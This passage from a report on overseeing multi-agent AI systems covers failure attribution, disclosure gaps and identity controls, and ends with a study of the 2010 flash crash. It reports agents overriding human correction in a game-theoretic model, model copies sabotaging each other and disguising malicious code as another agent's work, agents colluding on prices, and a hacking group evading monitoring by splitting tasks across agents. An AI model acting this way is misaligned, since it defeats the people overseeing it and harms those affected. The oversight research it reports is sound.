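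Some of those misses may occur because the right answer is unclear. When experts first labelled the new failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with 289 cases in which experts label failures from several perspectives instead of having to settle on one.

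Specialised systems have improved on the early scores. On the automatically assembled teams in Who&When, Naagarajan and Streif list a step accuracy of 42.9% for AgenTracer, a small model trained for the task, and 51.6% for a system called RAFFLES. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-weight model together with the software that runs it. On the failures that Chen and colleagues collected, it beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about 14 percentage points at identifying the responsible agent. Many of the general models in these comparisons are well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores may understate what an investigator could now achieve.

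### High scores that don't require an investigation

A larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures. Its creators produced each one by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only errors that made a successful run fail, so they know which step was decisive without asking experts. Su and colleagues left out the single-agent cases in *Who&When Pro* because models already scored close to the maximum on them.

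That apparent success may not carry over to real failures. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation, yet it found 95 to 100% of the inserted errors in the two agent systems that recorded reasoning text. In one of those systems, the reasoning also stopped immediately after the inserted error. Models trained on these cases scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. General models without that training started at 56 to 59% and lost at most nine points.

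On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of errors that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the agents' own. Anyone choosing a tool to investigate real incidents should therefore check how well it finds errors that agents made on their own.

Naagarajan and Streif found that an even simpler shortcut, always blaming the last step, was right 67 to 96% of the time on their own data. It worked because most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while it could still have finished the job. The convention was to label the point where the agent gave up, which was usually near the end. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66 (11%) had a step that made success impossible. On those, blaming the last step did little better than chance.

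These omissions are also hard to notice, because the agent raises no error and ends with a fluent reply. A language model asked to judge the runs called 99% of them failures, and its confidence scores did not separate failures from successes. Measuring how much an agent's activations differed from those in known successful runs worked better. Given one failed run and one successful run, this method ranked the failure as more suspicious 79% of the time, though only 62% when the failure left no surface sign. The agents worked alone with simulated customers, so a group might be harder to monitor. Like the probes described earlier, the method requires access to the model's internals.

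### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

A group of agents may fail even if every agent in it passes its own safety test. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

They start from an older model with one agent and one person. The agent can act immediately, wait for approval, or switch itself off. It is unsure whether its action would do good or harm, so waiting is attractive because the person will probably block a harmful action. Let μ be the value the agent expects from acting, σ its uncertainty about that value, and β a measure of how erratically the person decides. If the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution, it is willing to wait when

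|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent that is very sure of itself, or that thinks the person chooses badly, doesn't wait.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With σ and β both 1, the threshold is 0.5, so either agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off. But if both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, and the total value is a weighted average of the two campaigns' values. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

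For each combination, the table gives the value agent 1 expects, then the value agent 2 expects. It omits switching off, which is worse for both agents in all these cases.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects more from launching (0.41) than from waiting (0.39), so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both override the manager, although each would have expected a better result if both had waited.

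In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which trust matters more. Two countries' defence agents detect the same cyber threat. If both wait for instructions, each gets a payoff of 6. If one acts, the other gets 3 by acting too and 2 by waiting. Both waiting and both acting are therefore stable, and the outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

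Corrigibility carries over to any number of agents when the combined value of their actions is the sum of the separate values. This condition is easily broken. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together takes it past the threshold for acting.

The proof rests on strong assumptions. The main analysis covers two agents that answer to one person, choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and know each other's fixed beliefs. In the advertising example, each agent initially preferred waiting by only about 0.01, so a small shift was enough to change its choice. Real AI models also may not weigh expected values this way. The result shows that testing members individually isn't enough to infer a group's corrigibility, but it doesn't predict how often real groups will resist correction.

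Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began shutting down each other's programs and locking each other out. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's work. In 120 runs per model, copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

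An investigator who had to name one agent and one step would miss the main cause, a person who had given the agents incompatible instructions. Because of the disguises, the name attached to a piece of code is also poor evidence of who wrote it.

In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each request was harmless, and removing any one would have changed almost nothing, so this failure had no decisive step.

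Groups can also fail to use information that their members have. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong one, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on the other models.

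The tasks were artificial, and the agents all ran on Anthropic's models, usually the same one within a group. Anthropic expects agents in real use to act less alike, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. That could reduce failures caused by every agent making the same choice, but it might not help agents with conflicting instructions.

### Tracing a failure back

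Shared trace identifiers make logs from different agents easier to combine. The software gives each task a number that every agent passes on, and links each step to the earlier steps it relied on. Someone investigating the chairs could start from the late delivery and follow the links back to the hotel's email. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to search for the agent behind each sampled message, but with shared identifiers they could have simply looked it up.

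The evidence for this measure is indirect. Chen and colleagues showed that recording what each agent received helps, but they did not test identifiers separately. The logging software would have to assign the identifiers, because an agent that can disguise its code could also use another agent's number. Companies would also have to agree on a format and decide who may combine the records, a problem that financial regulators have faced in building a common record of trades.

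Replay lets investigators test a suspected cause. They restore the system to its state just before the suspected step, correct the step and let the agents continue. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, this raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Replay may help more when investigators use it to train better tools. *AgenTracer* describes a model trained on failures that researchers had replayed with corrections or created by inserting faults. The model's feedback improved the performance of existing systems by 4.8 to 14.2%, which suggests that even imperfect attribution can help developers fix agent systems.

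A single replay proves little because agents don't behave identically each time. If an unchanged run would succeed three times in ten by luck, one success after a correction might also be luck, so investigators need to repeat both the original and corrected runs. They also need the original model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the Hugging Face attack, and a safe copy of everything the agents interacted with. A company can restore its own database, but it can't reset a supplier's agent or make a customer unread an email.

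### Limiting contact and testing the whole group

Investigators would have less to examine if agents were allowed fewer communication channels. If 1,200 agents can communicate only through a coordinator among them, there are 1,199 channels to record instead of 719,400. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that less contact can reduce conflict. When groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game, some newer models combined most of their work successfully, but did so by hardly touching each other's files.

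Closing a channel doesn't always stop agents from coordinating. In a pricing game with three to eight competing sellers, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. The sellers needed that list to compete, so nobody could close it without ending the market. Restricting contact can also keep an agent from passing on a fact that the others need, and a single coordinator can spread its mistakes to every agent.

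Testing the whole group can reveal failures that tests of its members miss. The group decisions in Anthropic's study are an example, since a single agent with the same facts would have passed easily. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety documents companies publish with new models contain very few tests of groups. He also describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

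Whole-group tests require a lot of resources because a run with 1,200 agents provides only one observation of the group. By the rule of three, a handful of clean runs would therefore prove very little. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with simulations and then increasing the group's exposure to real consequences in stages. This advice assumes that one organisation controls every agent. The furniture company could test its four agents together this way, but it would need the hotel's cooperation to include the hotel's ordering agent.

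## What the public can learn about deployed agents

The furniture company could at least read its own agents' logs, but the hotel could not. Neither could the owner of a website the agents visited, or a researcher who wanted to know whether anyone had tested the agents. These people have to start with what companies publish.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge called basic safety disclosure "dangerously lagging" in its announcement of the results, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

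### Choosing and describing 30 agents

The researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidate agents, compared them with existing lists and consulted two experts on Chinese products. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, make changes on a computer and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work. It needed some sign of importance as well, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. These rules exclude specialised agents, such as those for legal analysis, and agents that companies use only internally.

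Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 entries, from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, which made the judgements more consistent, and a second person checked each entry. The researchers didn't test how the agents behaved. In December 2025 they sent the developers their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Just under a quarter responded, and only four gave substantive comments. The request ran over the year-end holidays, which probably lowered the response rate.

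### What the developers disclose

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Documented outside testing | 3 |
| Users can see detailed actions and the agent's reasoning | 10 |
| Users can see only a summary of the reasoning | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at a usage limit | 12 |
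| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Acts autonomously, with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| No documented practice of telling people that it is an AI system | 21 |
| A published name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and 135 of their 240 entries (56%) are empty. Of the 1,110 entries in the other fields, which include prices and features, only 92 (8%) are empty.

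Thirteen of the agents are especially autonomous. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclose safety tests of the agent itself for only four of them. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because a model that behaves well in conversation may still do damage once it has tools, memory and permission to act.

Even the figure of four is on the high side. Only Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, and its entry for internal tests cites one section of a report on the underlying model, Opus 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two agents with a dedicated safety report. The Index records whether a company published something relevant, which is easier to establish than whether it tested the agent well.

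### Undisclosed or absent

The Index uses "None" when a source confirms that something doesn't exist, and "None found" when the researchers found no public information. A "None found" entry for outside testing could mean that nobody tested the agent, that the developer kept the results private, or that the results are in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the researchers covered. Four of the five Chinese developers had published no safety framework, but they may follow one internally.

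This method can rarely confirm that something is absent, because a developer that has run no safety tests has little reason to write in and admit it. A developer with good results would probably want credit for them, so an entry that stays empty after a month's notice is slightly suspicious. But a developer may ignore the request on legal advice, or because the email reached the wrong person.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by trying the agents themselves. The Index found no documented way to stop HubSpot's agents, but a customer could start one and look for a stop button. A website owner can send an agent to her own site and see how it identifies itself. But neither can find out whether the developer ran safety tests.

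### One repair and five sets of records

A company that wanted to publish everything about a deployed agent wouldn't have all the information. Most agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, regardless of which company sells the agent. For example, HubSpot's agents use OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the surrounding software, and each customer decides what the agents may do. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see what the other contributes.

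Suppose a housing association with 8,000 flats buys agents from two vendors. The first vendor's agent reads tenants' emails and decides what needs repairing. The second vendor's agent books and pays contractors. One night a tenant reports that her boiler has lost pressure, which she could have fixed by topping up the water. By morning the association has ordered a new boiler for £3,200.

| Party | What it may hold | What it lacks |
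|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text its model read and wrote, unless it agreed not to keep it; the model's internals | The boiler's repair history; what happened after the model replied |
| Each agent's vendor | Its own instructions, software version and record of the agent's steps | The other vendor's records; usually the model's internals |
| Supplier of the booking tool | The order as it arrived | The reason for the order |
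| Cloud host | Computer use, network traffic and times | Usually, what the messages meant |
| Housing association | The tenant's email, its own settings and the invoice | How either agent reached its decision |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "broken attribution chain" for records that investigators can't join across organisations. Australia's industry department funded the report and published it in August, but it doesn't commit the government to any action. The report recommends identifiers that every party can check, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each participant on the record of its own agents' actions. A signature makes a record hard to disown, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

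The association would need to put these requirements in both contracts before anything went wrong, and it may be too small a landlord to have the bargaining power. Even willing vendors may use incompatible identity systems.

Buying agents from two vendors provides less independent checking than it seems to, because both agents may run on the same model. Even different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

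### Agents that no provider can watch

Someone can run an open-weight model and the agent software on one private machine. No model provider or cloud host then has a record of the agent's activity, and the owner decides whether to keep one. Using free agent software doesn't by itself prevent outside monitoring. OpenClaw, a popular agent released in January 2026, can run on a laptop while sending its prompts to a commercial model, whose provider may still be able to monitor them.

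*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. An ability that providers guard closely today could therefore be available on private machines within a year.

Internet-wide scans can find some of these machines. A scanning program sends a short request to each of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in the older internet address system, using a port (a numbered entry point) associated with popular software for running models, and records which machines answer. A badly configured server may also list its installed models.

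A scan misses machines behind home routers and company firewalls, which probably include most private ones. It also misses servers on unusual ports and most servers that have only IPv6 addresses, because there are far too many of those addresses to try. It can also overcount, since a server may change address between scans and security researchers set up decoys. A server's response doesn't show whether the model is running an agent or what the agent is doing. Scans mainly find servers whose owners are careless, so they are less likely to find those of someone planning a crime, who has a reason to be careful.

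Download counts are also a poor measure of how widely a model is used, because one person can download it and copy it to a thousand machines. The websites and payment companies an agent uses still have their own records, but an investigator may be unable to connect those records to the agent's owner.

The developer has the most influence before it releases the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend testing what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it to cause harm. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. They don't expect prevention to be enough, so they want societies to prepare for misuse.

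### What a customer can control from outside

The housing association can't see inside either model, but it is in a better position than an outsider because it can decide what the agents may access and what may pass between them. The Singapore document's companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, five of which are especially useful here: least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. The report calls its findings exploratory and describes practice for groups of agents as less settled than some other areas.

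Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions it needs. The agent that reads emails doesn't need access to rent accounts, and the booking agent might need approval for anything over £500. That limit would have made the boiler order wait for approval, however convincing the agent's reasoning was.

The limit can still fail if one agent acts for another. The email agent can't spend money, but it can ask the booking agent to do so, and the booking agent may treat the request as authorised. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the common standards for connecting agents make them easier to combine but don't establish that one agent can trust another's instructions. The association's payment system should therefore check every order itself.

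An agent should also check its spending limit at the moment of payment. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

For traceable identity, each agent needs its own account, linked to a named person who is responsible for it. If two agents log in as "repairs team", the payment record won't show which of them placed an order, or whether an employee did.

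The handoff between the agents is a good place to make the system auditable, because the association can record it without access to either model. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with a fixed form. They cite a study in which about a third of failures in groups of agents came from poor coordination, including missing information. The association's form could require the fault, the evidence for it and any simpler repair the tenant had tried. If the last field was empty, the software would return the form, and the email agent would have to ask the tenant. The email agent could instead fill the field with a guess, so someone should compare a sample of forms with the original emails.

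The system is interruptible only if the association can stop either agent separately, along with any helper agents it has started. Staufer and colleagues found that customers of some business platforms can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Stopping a faulty booking agent could then mean that nobody reads a tenant's email about a burst pipe.

Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. The association can't cancel an order on its own once a contractor has accepted it. A delay of a few hours before non-urgent orders become binding would probably prevent more unnecessary boiler purchases than a faster stop button.

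These measures work best when the association controls both agents. Once a contractor replies with its own agent, or a tenant has a personal agent write her emails, the association no longer has authority over the whole system. Reid and colleagues advise treating an unknown agent as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems.

### When a reviewer can't really review

Human oversight is the easiest of the five principles to satisfy on paper. The association can name a repairs manager and require her to approve every order. If the agents produce 300 orders a day and she has six hours to review them, she has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can check 60 and has to approve the other 240 with almost no review.

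Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers under this kind of pressure start to trust the system too much, tire of repeated requests and approve them by reflex. Over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. The log would still show 300 human approvals a day, and the manager could take the blame for a decision she had little chance of getting right.

More time won't help much if her screen shows only "Replace boiler, £3,200" and a button. She also needs the tenant's email, any photographs and the boiler's repair history, and the authority to pause the agents when she sees a pattern of mistakes.

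Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and letting software approve low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. The manager could then spend her time on the 60 most serious orders, if the software can identify them. It could miss one, for example, by marking a £90 visit as routine when the visit is for a gas leak that needs an emergency crew.

The association can measure how well she does by planting orders it knows are wrong. If she catches 12 out of 20, her detection rate is 60%, although with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. The association can then repeat the test with similar orders and give her plenty of time. If she catches nearly all of them, she needs a lighter workload. If she still misses eight, she probably needs better evidence or training.

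### Identifiers and registers

The association can issue identities to its own agents, but a website has to recognise other people's agents. A visiting program normally sends a short text label, which anyone can copy. A website can check the label by comparing the program's address with a published list, such as the one for OpenAI's crawlers. But Anthropic published no fixed addresses for its web agents when Staufer and colleagues compiled the Index.

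ChatGPT Agent goes further by signing each web request with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes, and an impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The signature identifies the product but not the customer. The method works only for agents that sign their requests, so it wouldn't have identified the OpenAI agents that wrote on the German wiki without permission unless they had signed theirs.

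Payment companies have more leverage than websites because they can make identification a condition of payment. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the merchant and the banks on both sides of a purchase see that an agent made it.

A register could link each agent to the person or company responsible for it. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. Without a link to owners, one person could create many agents that praised each other and appeared to be independent customers. The Moltbook figures are good evidence that counting agents can mislead, but they don't show that a register would prevent harm.

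Identifying itself can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on its site without identifying itself as an agent. If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it more easily. Perplexity argues that its assistant acts for a user much as a human assistant would. Unless websites offer identified agents something in return, developers have a reason to make their agents look like ordinary browsers.

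One objection to agent identifiers is that they can be used to track people. If a woman's agent looks for a divorce lawyer, then a flat and then a new bank account, a permanent identifier would let the three websites link her visits. A central register of owners would also attract thieves and could be used for surveillance. Anonymous credentials like the ones WhatsApp uses could reduce these risks.

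Full anonymity would make false crowds harder to detect, however, because websites couldn't tell when several agents have the same owner. One compromise is to give each owner a different pseudonym on each website. A site could then spot agents that share an owner, but sites couldn't match their records with each other without help from the register, which might require a court order.

Someone would also have to pay for all this. Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, made it cheap for websites to prove their identity and encrypt their traffic. Reid and colleagues note that agents have no equivalent, and that a company has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise one. Identities are also hard to cancel. Current decentralised systems mostly let them expire quickly instead, which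 is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

A compulsory identification scheme would burden hobbyists and small companies, while a criminal with an open-weight model could ignore it. Requiring identification for payments and account changes, but not for reading a web page, would avoid much of the loss of privacy. It would still cover many of the cases where a victim most needs to find the agent's owner.

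## Reconstructing the 2010 flash crash

Regulators had to oversee large numbers of automated systems with secret workings long before AI agents. Trading firms guard their programs much as AI companies guard their models, and an exchange sees only the orders those programs send. On 6 May 2010, such programs took part in a crash in which the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by almost 1,000 points. The market recovered most of the sudden loss within about twenty minutes. Explaining the crash took months, and people still disagree about parts of the explanation.

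### Thirty-six minutes

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to insure themselves against a fall. It trades only on CME, a Chicago exchange. Duffy (2010), then CME's executive chairman, told the US Senate that more than 250 firms and 9,000 user IDs were active in the contract around the time of the crash.

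Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. In the early afternoon a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
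| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, about 9% down on the day |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |
| 3:08 | The crash is over |

The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

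By 2:45 the buy orders waiting on the exchange covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. Duffy described a drop of 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts.

That drop triggered CME's stop logic, a rule that halts trading when automatic sell orders are about to push the price outside a set range. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers returned, and the E-mini began to recover as soon as trading resumed.

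The pause did not cover individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Many firms' programs had automatically stopped trading because prices were moving too fast, and some sell orders met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 each, briefly sold for one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the shares' recent prices.

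### Why the records did not fit together

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The agencies released preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) announced the final joint report on 1 October in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*.

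Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010) reports that investigators examined more than 19 billion traded shares, and each exchange's best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. But the exchanges and the brokers' regulator kept separate records of orders. Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction* describes how dozens of regulators worked for four months and found records that did not match and were sometimes inaccurate or inaccessible.

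The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains why combining such records is hard. Staff first have to translate them into one format, and then need a detail that appears in both records, such as an order number, to show that two entries describe the same order. If the records share no such detail, staff may have to match entries by hand or give up.

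Regulators could also ask brokers for customers' trades through a system called electronic blue sheets. It covered only completed trades, so it left out all changed or cancelled orders. It gave names and account numbers, but a fund that used three brokers would appear under three account numbers, with nothing to mark them as belonging to one customer.

Mismatched clocks made the order of events uncertain. The E-mini's sharpest drop took half a second, so if two exchanges' clocks disagreed by a second, an investigator could not tell whether a sale of shares came before or after that drop.

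### How far the records settled the cause

Early rumours blamed a trader's typing error or hackers. The preliminary report found no evidence of either and offered six working hypotheses, which Euromoney called "not very illuminating". The final report described a sequence of events. The fund company's sale came when traders were nervous and buyers were few, fast traders passed the contracts among themselves, and other traders spread the fall to shares by buying cheap futures and selling the matching stocks. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

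In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of American financial advisers to small investors named reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributor to the crash. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. *The Flash Crash* tested this belief against CME's records and concluded that these firms did not cause the crash. They traded as they had on the three previous days, with high volume and small holdings.

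Their usual behaviour still seems to have made the fall worse. They bought from the large sellers, then sold quickly to keep their holdings small, competing with those same sellers for the few remaining buyers. A regulator who had tested one of these programs a week earlier would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

The records also complicate the case against the fund company. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering, so a sale of that size could crash the market only if buyers were already scarce. This doesn't clear the company, because its program kept selling when buyers were scarce.

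In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give other traders a false picture of supply and demand. On the day of the crash, his software kept very large sell orders just above the market price for more than two hours, moving them whenever the price approached. The joint report had not identified him. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

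Officials said his orders had contributed to the shortage of buyers but avoided calling them the only cause. Critics pointed out that he had switched the software off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. Neither fact rules out that he had weakened the market beforehand. His conviction established that he broke the law, but not how much of the crash he caused.

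With good records, investigators could rule out some theories, put the main events in order and identify who was selling. They could not determine what would have happened if one participant had not traded, because nobody can rerun the day without that participant. The same difficulty arises when people try to find the decisive step in a failure among AI agents.

### One record of every order

WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* quotes the SEC as calling its own data systems "outdated and inadequate" for overseeing such a market. The SEC proposed a common record on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, according to its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The final rule, published as the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), required the exchanges and the brokers' regulator to plan and build the record.

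The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, links different firms' reports on the same order in what its designers call a daisy chain. Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell 5,000 shares. The broker gives the order a number and passes it to a second broker, which assigns another number and sends 3,000 shares to one exchange and 2,000 to another. Each firm reports what it did, with the details needed to match its report to the next firm's. The central system joins the reports under a common identifier, so a regulator can follow the order from the fund's instruction to each sale or cancellation.

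A separate code identifies each customer across brokers and accounts, which would have saved the 2010 investigators a lot of work. Orders are harder to trace to customers when a broker combines several customers' orders into one. Firms now have until January 2028 to meet some of the rules for linking those orders, according to Learn Laws' *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements* (2026).

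The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. It covers shares and stock options but not futures, so anyone investigating the same crash today would still have to combine its data with CME's records of E-mini trading.

The SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges originally budgeted over $248 million for 2025, and after cuts the 2026 budget was still about $156 million. Costs were higher partly because the system received more data than planned. The 2016 plan anticipated 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but by 2024 the system was receiving 154 trillion a year, more than ten times as many.

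Brokers paid for the CAT but had no vote on the committee that ran it and controlled its spending. Each exchange had one vote, so companies that owned several exchanges had several votes. The brokers' regulator complained that four such groups held 21 of the 27 votes. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the system for sharing the costs, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. The temporary replacement divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or other responsible body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Industry groups have challenged that too, and a separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's power to require the CAT at all.

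The original design would have stored customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers with their trades. Because of privacy objections, the SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and Americans' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal details they had already collected. The record still includes the customer code, so a regulator can see that one person placed orders through several brokers, but has to ask a broker who that person is. This seems a good compromise for investigators, who can wait for an answer, though a detailed trading history might still identify a well-known investor.

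On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and fund it through Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the plan aims to save more than $100 million a year and that brokers would keep reporting much the same data. One industry group had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Government ownership would make one agency responsible for the cost, but it would do little to reassure people who mainly fear government surveillance.

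The proposal would also require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and comments on it are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two clocks that obey the rule could still differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for fast programs to trade many times.

### Price limits and trading pauses

The other response to the crash was to pause trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves, which did not require anyone to know who was trading or why. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists recommendations that a joint advisory committee made in February 2011, but the exchanges had begun these pauses within weeks of the crash. In 2013 they started to replace the pauses with a system called limit up-limit down.

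The limit up-limit down rule sets price limits around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's stock at $40, the limits are usually 5% either way, so it can't trade below $38 or above $42. If the best available price stays stuck at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture's shares could not have traded at one cent, as they did during the crash.

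A second rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. Trading ends for the day if the fall reaches 20%. The old threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the flash crash didn't quite reach.

None of these rules requires access to a trading firm's software. The CFTC did propose in 2015 to let its staff inspect the source code of trading programs without a subpoena. Firms objected that this would expose their most valuable secrets, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020, which did not change how the price limits worked.

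The price limits have worked fairly well, with some exceptions. On 24 August 2015 they caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds, mostly in the funds. Some of these funds fell far below the value of the stocks they held, partly because traders could not work out a fair price while related securities were paused. The exchanges later changed how a paused stock reopens.

Falling prices triggered the market-wide halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days the S&P 500 closed below the level at which trading had stopped, down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. On the fourth, it recovered slightly and closed down 5.2%. A halt gives people time to assess bad news, and there was plenty of real bad news that month, so the further falls don't show that the halts failed. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, although nobody can say how those days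 would have gone without the halts.

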